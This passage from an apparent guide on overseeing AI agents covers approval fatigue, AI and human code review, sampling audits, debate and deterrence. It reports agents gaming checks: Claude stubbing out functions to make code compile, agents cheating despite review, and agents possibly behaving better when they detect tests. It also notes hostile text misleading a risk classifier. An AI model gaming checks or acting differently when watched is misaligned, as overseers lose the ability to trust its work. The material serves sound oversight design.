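Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. About half of those who used it from the command line had written rules that approve some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules allow anything that runs through Python, and a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

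To measure how often people accept a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If reviewers caught 13.6% of faults, they would miss about 17 of the 20 in the example.

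Developers at work might do better, since the testers were not protecting their own files. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest, so fatigue might not explain the whole decline. Anthropic published the experiment to support its decision to make auto mode the default. Even so, the detection rate could be several times higher in practice and still be far below 0.9.

Citigroup's trader, who dismissed 646 of 711 warnings in one pop-up, was in a worse position, because the software presented them all at once.

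### A company that doubled its output

Programmers have long used full review for changes to shared code. The author submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it is merged into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this practice at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

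The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
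| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Within months of the order, AI review covered more than human review did. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, but this probably became less common because they had more and longer changes to read.

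Careful review also remained slow. The slowest tenth of pull requests that got a human comment took at least 73 hours to complete in early 2026, up from 63 hours before the surge. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass human review.

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, which cancel an earlier change, fell slightly. One might expect it to rise if people had stopped catching important faults. Developers' revert rates did not rise after they started using AI, and developers were not especially likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it is a good reason not to assume that the extra code was bad.

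Reverts measure only part of quality, however. Somebody has to notice a fault before they can revert the change, and they may repair it with new code instead. A missing check on who may see customer addresses could remain in the program for years without causing a revert. The measure also leaves out service failures and code that has become harder to maintain. The retailer's migration script, which lost 1,400 customers and passed its checks, would have counted as a success.

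This was one company with unlimited spending on AI tools, but other evidence suggests that reviewers are under pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 developers, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that AI pull requests were less likely to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few people who submit many AI pull requests may account for it.

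### How human work limits what AI delivers

Even if reviewers kept catching problems at a high rate, they could handle only so much work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how far AI's effect reaches, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The study matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the increase about six months after adoption, for early tools that complete code as a person types and for interactive agents such as Claude Code.

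| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases to users | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30% when these tools were combined with agents that work unattended. They attribute the gap to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it, including review. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

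A simplified version of one stage in the model shows how strong this limit is. Let X be the amount of AI output and H the amount of human effort, both equal to 1 at the start and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, the stage produces

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI output doubles and human effort stays the same, Y rises by 21%, and even unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%. Doubling both AI output and human effort doubles Y. On these assumptions, a company that requires a person to read everything soon gains very little from a faster agent.

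The study does not separate review from other human work, such as deciding what to build and preparing a release. Agents may also write longer code for the same job, which would inflate the increase in lines. But the effect shrinks between pull requests and releases too, where longer code matters less.

### Full review by another AI

In Anthropic's experiment, the AI classifier that reviews commands in auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and this rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may reflect the work they were doing.

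An earlier test used actions that Anthropic's own agents had tried to take in real work. The classifier first runs a fast filter that blocks anything doubtful, then a slower stage that reconsiders whatever the filter blocked. The next table shows what the rates Anthropic measured would produce for 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful.

| Setting | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
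|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 19 | 1 | 848 |
| Both stages | 17 | 3 | 40 |

The second stage removes about 800 false alarms but adds roughly two misses. Each remaining false alarm does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the work. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it refers the matter to the user. The miss rate of 17% comes from only 52 harmful actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

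In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR", which did not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic has not found a change to the instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

Finding faults in code is harder than blocking dangerous commands. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 code changes from public projects, each with a bug that people had later confirmed. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, at an average cost of $2.97. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

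Results were up to 25.5% lower on 800 changes from one large company's private code. Fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, so the reviewer had to understand the rest of the program. Large changes were also harder to review. A supervisor can address both problems by asking for smaller changes and giving the reviewer access to the whole project. OpenAI reports that access to the whole project and permission to run the code improved its own reviewer's detection and precision (the share of reported problems that are real).

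Yang and colleagues measured only whether the reviewer found the known bug, not how often it flagged good code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that AI reviewers often say correct code fails its requirements, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse.

As faults become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of rejections. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six reviewers on short functions. At their error rates, correct code would account for 12.1% of rejections if 30% of the code were faulty, and 34.7% if 10% were. If the error rates stayed the same when only 0.2% of the code was faulty, about 97% of rejections would be of correct code. A person would have to read around 30 reports to find one real fault, and would face the low-prevalence effect again.

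A developer can adjust the reviewer to report less. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz (2025) explains that a model asked for every possible issue will find more real bugs but also report more false ones. If it reports only serious, high-confidence bugs, it misses more. OpenAI's reviewer checks every internal pull request, and more than 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. These reactions are good evidence that its comments are useful, but they don't measure how many bugs it misses.

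### Blind spots that reviewers share

A second AI reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of faults. If their misses are independent, 4% of faults get past both, or fewer than one of the 20. If they miss the same faults, 20% get past both, or four of the 20, the same as with one reviewer.

Trębacz explains that OpenAI uses the same Codex model to write and review code. The model may therefore overlook the same problem in both roles. Using a separate conversation and different instructions for the review helps, but doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. Reviewers can also miss the same problem because they have the same incomplete information, as when the AI reviewers in the older coding frameworks approved insecure code that matched the plan.

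*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes an extreme case in which AI agents searched for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. More than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against each finding, unanimously endorsed a serious flaw that did not exist. If 80 agents each had an independent, even chance of rejecting it, the probability of a unanimous endorsement would be about 1 in 10²⁴. A single test refuted the finding. A supervisor would do better to spend money on running the code than on a tenth AI opinion.

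People and AI also share some blind spots. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, the human and AI reviewers would have caught 82.1%. Using both is worthwhile if the people have time to read properly, because human reviewers were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain and AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs.

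Adding inattentive people achieves much less. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them. Together, the classifier and the testers would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the 89.0% the classifier caught alone.

### What replaced line-by-line reading in the Bun rewrite

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. In May 2026, its creator used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude working at once translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. The finished change added more than a million lines. Reading them once, at 400 lines an hour, would take one person over a year of full-time work.

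Sumner read a good deal of the code side by side with the original, but relied mainly on other checks.

1. Before the translation began, Claude and Sumner wrote a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. They tried it on three files before starting on the other 1,445.
2. Two AI reviewers examined every change. They saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and their instructions told them to assume it was wrong.
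3. Rust's compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many memory errors automatically. It reported about 16,000 errors of all kinds, which the agents then fixed.
4. The existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks on some systems, had to pass on all six supported platforms. Sumner confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.

When an agent made a mistake, Sumner usually changed the process instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when asked to make everything compile, Claude replaced some functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within hours. This kind of correction can prevent the same fault in thousands of places, while someone reviewing line by line has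 to catch it each time.

The translation still introduced 19 known regressions, or breaks in things that had worked before. In one, a line that updated a list of files sat inside a debugging check. Zig runs code inside such a check in every version of the program, but Rust removes it from the version users receive. The Zig and Rust lines looked almost the same and the program worked in testing, so a reviewer comparing them could easily have approved the change.

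Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. The 19 regressions are only those found so far. Bun also had advantages that many projects lack. The old program showed what the new one should do, and its tests did not depend on the language it was written in. The retailer's migration is similar, because software can compare every row in the new table with the old one. When an agent designs a new program or chooses a supplier, a reviewer has no earlier version to check its work against.

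## Auditing a sample: how many details to check and which

A supervisor who spends 30 seconds on each execution detail would need 83 hours to check all 10,000, but can check 300 in two and a half hours. In a sampling audit, the supervisor uses those 300 to judge the rest. How much the sample reveals depends on how common the faults are and how the supervisor chose the details.

### The chance of finding at least one fault

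With a defect rate p and a detection rate d, a check on a randomly chosen detail has a chance of p × d of finding a fault and a chance of 1 − pd of finding nothing. If the checks are independent, n of them all find nothing with probability (1 − pd)^n. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − pd)^n

For a 95% chance, (1 − pd)^n must be 0.05 or less, so the supervisor needs n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pd) checks, rounded up. The table gives n for three detection rates.

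| Defect rate (p) | Reviewer notices every fault | Reviewer notices half | Reviewer notices 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 440 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,202 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 22,026 |

The last column uses the share of testers who refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. The sample has to be about ten times larger if faults are ten times rarer, and roughly twice as large if the detection rate is halved.

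The formula assumes a very large number of details, and some combinations are impossible in practice. If 10 of 10,000 details were faulty, a reviewer who noticed 13.6% of faults would have only a 77% chance of noticing at least one, even after reading all 10,000. In that case the supervisor should look for a better reviewer before enlarging the sample.

### What a clean sample shows

A sample with no faults does not show that the unchecked details have none. By the rule of three, after n clean checks, the fault rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 approximates −ln(0.05). After 300 clean checks, the upper limit is 1%, which still allows 100 faults among 10,000 details. If the reviewer notices only half of the faults, the limit doubles to 2%.

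Financial auditors use the same arithmetic. In an example from *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, an auditor tests how often staff failed to follow a required procedure. If 60 sampled items show no failures, the auditor may conclude that the true rate is unlikely to exceed 5%. The formula gives a sample size of 59. GAO (2026) accepts 90% confidence in its *Financial Audit Manual*, which reduces the number to 45, and allows a few failures in larger samples.

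| Items checked | Deviations allowed, if the tolerable rate is 5% |
|---|---|
| 45 | 0 |
| 78 | 1 |
| 105 | 2 |
| 132 | 3 |
| 158 | 4 |

Before copying these numbers, a supervisor should consider whether the 5% suits the details being checked. It may suit a check for missing signatures, since a payment without a signature can still be correct. For commands that could destroy data, even one fault in 1,000 may be too many, and ruling out that rate with 90% confidence takes 2,302 checks that find no fault.

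GAO also advises against enlarging a sample after a disappointing result, unless the auditor planned for it. Suppose a supervisor checks 45 details, finds one fault, and then checks 33 more, hoping to meet the requirement for a sample of 78. If the true defect rate is 5%, the second check raises the probability of wrongly passing the agent from 10% to 14%. Under both standards, an auditor who cannot check a selected item normally counts it as a deviation, so a supervisor should not replace a detail that has no log with one that does.

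### Small numbers of details

The number of details a supervisor needs to check depends little on how many there are in total. If 1% are faulty and the supervisor notices every fault in the sample, a 95% chance of finding at least one requires checking 299 details out of a million, 294 out of 10,000, 258 out of 1,000, or 225 out of 500. People often set the sample as a percentage instead, such as 5% of everything the agent does. With 500 details, a 5% sample is 25 details and has only a 23% chance of including a fault.

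The required number falls because a reviewer who never checks the same detail twice gradually uses up the clean ones, which makes each remaining detail slightly more likely to be faulty. If K of N details are faulty, the exact chance that n checks miss them all is

(N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × … (n factors)

A close approximation to the sample needed for a 95% chance is

n ≈ (N − (K − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/K))

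With 10 faults among 1,000 details, this gives 995.5 × 0.2589, or 257.7, which rounds up to 258. GAO considers the correction small unless the sample is more than a tenth of the total.

### One ruinous command and one fault in 300 places

Suppose one of the 10,000 details is a command that erases the company's database. A random sample of 500 has a 5% chance of including it, and the chance of catching it is lower if the reviewer might not recognise the danger. The supervisor would have to check 9,500 details to have a 95% chance of including it. If the reviewer finds no harmful details in the sample of 500, there could still be up to 60 such commands among the 10,000, by the rule of three.

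Finding the command after it ran would also be too late, as in the PocketOS case. The supervisor could instead review a random 5% of commands before they run, but this would prevent at most one such disaster in 20.

Suppose the agent has copied one faulty line of code into 300 of the 10,000 places. Checking just 99 places at random gives a 95% chance of finding a copy, and a sample of 500 would contain about 15. After finding one, the supervisor can search for the same line and repair the rest. Coding agents tend to copy nearby insecure code, so a small audit can be very useful to a software team.

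When faults occur together, a sample can also be less likely to catch them than its size suggests. Suppose the 10,000 details come from 200 runs of 50 details each, and two runs went completely wrong. A random sample of 300 details would almost certainly include one from a bad run. Six complete runs also contain 300 details, but the chance that they include a bad run is only 6%. Complete runs are easier to understand because they show how each choice affects the next, so a supervisor might reasonably read a few of them as well as a scattered sample.

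### Choosing the list to sample from

The PCAOB warns that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and the same limit applies to a sample from any list. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, the auditor should start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts.

In the retailer's case, if the supervisor drew 300 rows from the new table and compared them with the old one, every row would match, because the 1,400 missing customers could not be in the sample. If the supervisor instead drew 300 rows from the old table and looked for them in the new one, the chance of finding the loss would be 88%, or 95% with 427 rows. For the same reason, a sample of an agent's actions should come from the software's log, not the agent's summary.

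### Dividing the details into groups

In a random sample, most checks fall on whatever the agent does most often. If 9,800 of the 10,000 details are edits to files and 200 are database commands, a sample of 500 will contain only about 10 of the commands. In a stratified sample, the supervisor divides the details into groups and decides how many to check in each. Checking all 200 commands and 300 of the edits takes the same number of checks and raises the chance of including a ruinous database command from 5% to 100%, though the supervisor learns slightly less about the edits.

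The PCAOB similarly recommends that auditors individually examine any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, such as one so large that an error in it alone could make the accounts misleading, and sample from the rest.

The supervisor has to estimate the faults in each group separately and then add the results. Suppose the audit finds 4 faulty commands among the 200 and 3 faulty edits among the 300. The 3 faulty edits suggest about 98 faults among all 9,800 edits, so the estimated total is 102. Dividing the 7 faults by the 500 checks would give 1.4%, or 140 faults. That estimate is too high because database commands have a higher fault rate and make up a much larger share of the sample than of the agent's work.

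### Weighting the sample by money

When the details are purchases, a supervisor may care more about how much money the agent wasted than how many orders were wrong. Auditors can use monetary unit sampling, which gives every pound an equal chance of selection. The auditor lists the orders with a running total, picks a random starting pound and then selects further pounds at a fixed interval. The auditor then fully checks each order that contains a selected pound.

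Suppose the retailer's agent has spent £20,000 on seven orders. The supervisor chooses an interval of £5,000 and a random start of £2,000, which selects the 2,000th, 7,000th, 12,000th and 17,000th pounds spent.

| Order | Amount | Position in the running total | Chance of selection | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing tape | £900 | 1–900 | 18% | Not selected |
| Label printers | £1,600 | 901–2,500 | 32% | £400 too much |
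| Gloves | £400 | 2,501–2,900 | 8% | Not selected |
| Forklift parts | £8,000 | 2,901–10,900 | 100% | £500 too much |
| Shelving | £1,100 | 10,901–12,000 | 22% | Fair price |
| Laptops | £2,800 | 12,001–14,800 | 56% | Not selected |
| Scanners | £5,200 | 14,801–20,000 | 100% | Fair price |

GAO's worksheet shows how to project the result. The agent overpaid by 25% for the printers. That order represents a £5,000 interval, so it adds 25% of £5,000, or £1,250, to the estimate. The forklift parts cost more than the interval, so they were certain to be sampled and represent only themselves. They add only their actual overpayment of £500, which brings the estimate to £1,750.

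Four selections are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the method works the same way with more. If a supervisor selected 300 individual pounds at regular intervals from £1 million of spending and found nothing wrong, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about £10,000 on the total overpayment.

This method is also hard to evade by splitting orders. Five orders of £2,300 contain the same number of pounds as one of £11,500, so on average the method makes the same number of selections from them.

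However, GAO recommends this method mainly for finding amounts that are too high, and only when errors are fairly rare. It would also never select an action that costs nothing, such as deleting a table. For such actions, the supervisor could replace the price with an estimate of the possible damage, such as the number of customer records a command can change.

### Choosing by risk score

Software can estimate the risk of each detail from features such as the server it affects, the permissions it uses and whether anyone can reverse it. The supervisor might then check every high-risk detail, 20% of the medium-risk ones and 1% of the rest.

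Because every detail has a known chance of selection, the supervisor can still estimate the total number of faults by counting each fault found as 1 divided by its chance of selection and adding the results. A high-risk fault counts once, a medium-risk one five times and a low-risk one 100 times, so finding a single low-risk fault changes the estimate a lot.

Risk scores work best for dangers somebody has already thought of. A score based only on a command's wording would have missed "migrate diff", as would a list of forbidden words.

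### Letting two AIs argue over what to check

A second AI can read all the details and select a few for a person to inspect. This could work far better than random selection, since the best AI code reviewer in Yang and colleagues' tests found most of the known bugs. But a person who sees only one AI's selection cannot tell what it left out.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Each has an incentive to point out the weakest part of the other's case. If one AI claims that the migration copied every customer, the other can name a customer who is missing. The judge can then settle the dispute by looking up one row, whereas random sampling needed 427 rows for a 95% chance of finding the loss.

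Disputes about totals take longer to settle. Suppose the AIs disagree about the combined value of the gift vouchers on 200,000 customer records. The first AI gives a subtotal for each half of the list, and the second chooses a half that it considers wrong. They keep halving the disputed part in this way, and after 18 rounds they disagree about a single record, which the judge can check.

The 2018 paper tested the idea only on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that had to recognise a digit from six of the image's 784 pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels. Both methods revealed six pixels, but the debaters chose more useful ones.

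*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested debate by having human judges answer questions about a long text they could not read, using human debaters' arguments and short quotations. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who might be defending the wrong answer. Their position resembles that of a supervisor who has no time to read the whole log, although the debaters were people and the text was a story.

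The original theory of debate allowed the honest debater an amount of computing that grows exponentially with the task, which no real system could manage. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules that let an honest debater win with a feasible amount of computing, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. This is a mathematical result, so it doesn't show that people will judge real debates well.

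The judge may be the weaker part of the arrangement. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used debate speeches that an AI wrote under instructions that fixed the evidence and the conclusion but varied the style connecting them. As its title states, the paper concludes that these biases compromise the method. A supervisor can reduce this risk by asking the judge to open the disputed file or row instead of deciding which AI argued better. That won't help when neither AI has noticed the fault, which is more likely if both run on the same model.

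### Keeping some checks random

Some checks should remain random, however good the selection method is. Suppose an AI selects 500 of 10,000 details and a person finds 12 faults among them. This result can't be used to estimate how many faults are in the other 9,500. GAO tells auditors that results from items they selected for their risk apply only to those items, and that projecting them to the rest is incorrect.

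The supervisor could then check 300 of the remaining details at random. If 3 were faulty, the estimate for all 9,500 would be 95 faults, so the AI would have found only 12 of about 107. Because that estimate rests on only 3 faults, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 275. Even at 20, the AI would have missed more faults than it found. The 3 faults would also show the supervisor what kind the AI overlooks.

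Random checks also prevent anyone from predicting which details will go unchecked. If a supervisor always inspects orders above £2,500, a supplier or a dishonest employee can avoid inspection by keeping orders just below that amount. Unpredictability matters most when an audit is supposed to discourage bad behaviour as well as find it.

### Road building in Indonesia

An audit can detect faults that have already occurred, and it can deter new ones if those being audited behave better because they expect it. Most of the evidence on deterrence comes from studies of people, including two large studies of public spending that measured it directly.

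*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Normally, each project had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

To measure how much money went missing, Olken sent engineers to every village after construction. They dug ten small holes at random places in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much material is normally lost during honest construction.

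In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. This difference of 8.5 percentage points narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Olken included smaller works such as drains and retaining walls, the difference was 9.1 points and significant. One analysis of the road spending alone reduced the effect to 4.8 points. Olken's overall estimate is about eight points.

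The reduction appears to have come from the threat of an audit. Some villages had audits both during and after construction, and others only after. The later audit took place after the engineers had measured the roads. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were usually procedural faults, such as missing receipts, that did not prove theft. Some officials may also have switched to favouritism in hiring, which the auditors did not check. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. They may have been hired because they were reliable workers, but Olken considers favouritism more likely.

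### Audits by lottery in Brazil

Brazil's government began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery in 2003. By February 2015, it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spent one or two weeks in each municipality, examining accounts and inspecting public works. A municipality's average chance of selection in any one lottery was 1.3%, but over a mayor's term the chance ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state.

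Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities being audited for the first time with others that the same random lottery had already selected for an audit. Those with an earlier audit had 7.9% fewer acts of corruption, such as paying for school meals that never arrived. Earlier audits had no clear effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or poor storage of supplies.

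Mayors also seem to have learned from audits elsewhere. Where a municipality had a local AM radio station, each additional neighbouring municipality audited reduced its corruption by 7.5%. An audit made later legal action against a municipality's officials about 20% more likely, and Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the reduction in corruption.

An experiment by Zamboni and Litschig tested the threat of a sampling audit. In 2009, the Brazilian government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. The announcement raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and reduced the share of local purchasing processes with waste or corruption by about 20%. The threat therefore changed behaviour in places that auditors never visited.

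### Whether an audit can deter an AI agent

These officials could lose elections, their reputations and sometimes their freedom. An audit could deter an AI agent only if the agent's choices depend on whether it expects a check and what happens if it fails. Training might create that dependence. Suppose an agent earns one more point for skipping the retailer's bad dates than for repairing them. Auditors check 4% of runs, notice 70% of the skipped rows they inspect, and deduct 50 points each time. The average deduction is 0.04 × 0.7 × 50, or 1.4 points, so repairing the dates earns more and training should favour it. With a deduction of 20 points, the average is 0.56, and skipping still earns more.

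Most companies rent a model and can't train it this way. They could tell the agent that someone will audit its work, but they have little reason to rely on that warning. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a reviewer reject a teammate's cheating still cheated about as often as agents that had seen no earlier work, although the two groups were not in identical situations.

Many of the failures in earlier cases were mistakes, which the threat of an audit does little to prevent. The agent that gave Prisma the address of a live database probably did not know what the command would do to it. Brazil's audits likewise reduced corruption but not mismanagement. If training penalises an agent only for faults in the details that auditors check, the agent may learn to take shortcuts in details they don't check, as some Indonesian officials may have done when they hired relatives.

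Audits can still influence the people around an agent. A supplier that would lose a contract for exceeding a set defect rate has a reason to test its agent more carefully, and so does the employee who writes the agent's instructions.

Deterrence also complicates measurement. An estimate from only those of Olken's villages that expected an audit would have put missing money at 19.2%, although 27.7% was missing where audits were rare. Similarly, if an agent behaves better when it expects a check, runs it can recognise as tests will make its ordinary work look safer than it is, and a larger sample of those runs would not correct the bias.

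The supervisor can avoid much of this problem by sampling ordinary work and choosing the details after the agent has finished, so that nothing in the task shows which ones a reviewer will read. The supervisor can also test whether the defect rate differs when the agent expects review, by giving it similar tasks with and without a notice that a reviewer will inspect the work. This takes many checks when defects are rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the defect rate from 1% with the notice to 3% without it, the supervisor would need to check nearly 800 details in each group.

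## Choosing limits, full review or sampling for each kind of detail

A supervisor can use different methods for different kinds of detail. Someone can correct a badly formatted file in a minute but may never recover a payment sent to the wrong account, so the two need different checks. In the procedure below, the supervisor sorts the details and then picks a method for each group.

1. List the execution details from the logs of several completed runs.
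2. Group them by how much a fault would cost, whether anyone could reverse it, and how far the same fault is likely to repeat.
3. Set hard limits that rule out the worst losses or make them smaller.
4. For each group, estimate the cost of a check and the loss it prevents on average.
5. Review every detail in the groups where a check prevents more than it costs, and sample the rest.
6. Correct the estimates with the results, and compare again each month.

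### Sorting the details

The size of a loss depends on whether anyone can reverse it. Deleting a table might cost $500 of an engineer's time if a tested backup exists and $200,000 if none does, so the supervisor should choose a check based on the loss that remains after recovery. Sampling suits faults that repeat, because finding one copy lets the supervisor repair them all, while a single ruinous command calls for a limit or a full review.

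People often disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions by coding agents and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, so it is safer to define the groups by facts that software can read, such as the server, the amount of money or the type of command. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends sorting actions by fixed rules. If a language model sorted them, hostile text in a web page or file could cause it to label a dangerous request as low-risk.

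*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible order for such rules. The software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a safe list, and sends the rest, including unfamiliar actions, to a person. Broad categories of action block a lot of harmless work, and very narrow ones need constant maintenance.

### Comparing the cost of a check with the loss it prevents

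Let L be the loss a fault causes and c the cost of one check. A check finds a fault with probability p × d, the defect rate times the detection rate. If the check happens before the detail takes effect, finding the fault prevents a loss of L. Reviewing every detail in a group is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 choices a month, 0.2% of them are faulty, a reviewer notices 80% of faults and a check costs $5.

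| Group | Details a month | Loss per fault | Average saving per check | Decision | Cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | 9,000 | $500 | $0.80 | Sample 5% | $2,250 |
| Expensive to reverse | 950 | $5,000 | $8 | Review all | $4,750 |
| Irreversible | 50 | $200,000 | $320 | Review all | $250 |

The checks cost $7,250 a month, compared with $50,000 for reviewing everything. A fair comparison should also count the faults that get through. The next table assumes that sampling happens too late to prevent any losses.

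| Policy | Cost of checks | Average remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $38,500 | $38,500 |
| Review everything | $50,000 | $7,700 | $57,700 |
| Review 1,000 details and sample 450 | $7,250 | $14,900 | $22,150 |

With these numbers, reviewing everything costs more than reviewing nothing, because most of the money goes on details where a fault does little damage.

Averages can hide a serious risk, however. Even if the company reviews every irreversible detail, the reviewer misses a fifth of the faults, which leaves about a 21% chance of at least one $200,000 loss over a year of 600 such details. A small firm might not survive that loss, so hard limits come first in the procedure. If a protected backup cut the loss to $2,000, a missed fault would be a nuisance and a check would save only $3.20 on average, so sampling would be enough.

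Overloading the reviewers could change these decisions. If each $5 check takes five minutes, the 1,450 checks take about 121 hours a month, which is most of a full-time job. If an overloaded reviewer's detection rate fell from 0.8 to 0.4, a check on the middle group would save $4, less than the $5 it costs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's load and tracking how many planted errors the reviewer catches.

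### Why sample a group that isn't worth reviewing

The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave manufacturers a similar rule. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), inspecting parts is worthwhile only if the share that are faulty is greater than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a faulty one. In one example, testing a circuit cost $0.30 and repairing a television cost $30, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% of circuits were faulty. The actual rate was 0.015%, but the manufacturer tested every circuit and wasted $17.76 on each television.

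Deming's rule leads to checking either everything or nothing. Under it, the supervisor should check none of the 9,000 cheap details, since checking a sample of 450 costs $2,250 and would prevent at most $360 of losses. But the supervisor also learns from the sample whether the defect rate is still 0.2%, and an agent's rate can change overnight when its developer updates the model. SPC for Excel warns that even "no inspection" means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. Papadakis also points out that the rule assumes continuous monitoring, which prevents a faulty process's batches from reaching inspection.

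Sampling can also be the cheapest choice when one error leads to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with a, the share of actions that nobody reviews, h, the expected harm from one of them, and β, the strength with which errors spread. The average cost per action is

(1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa)

If errors do not spread (β = 0), the policy with the lowest total cost is again to review every action or none. If errors spread strongly enough, the best share to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh). In one example, where the harm is a third of the cost of a review, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. Most supervisors could not measure β, but they can sample more heavily where the agent builds on its own earlier work, as in a growing program.

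### When the defect rate is wrong by a factor of ten

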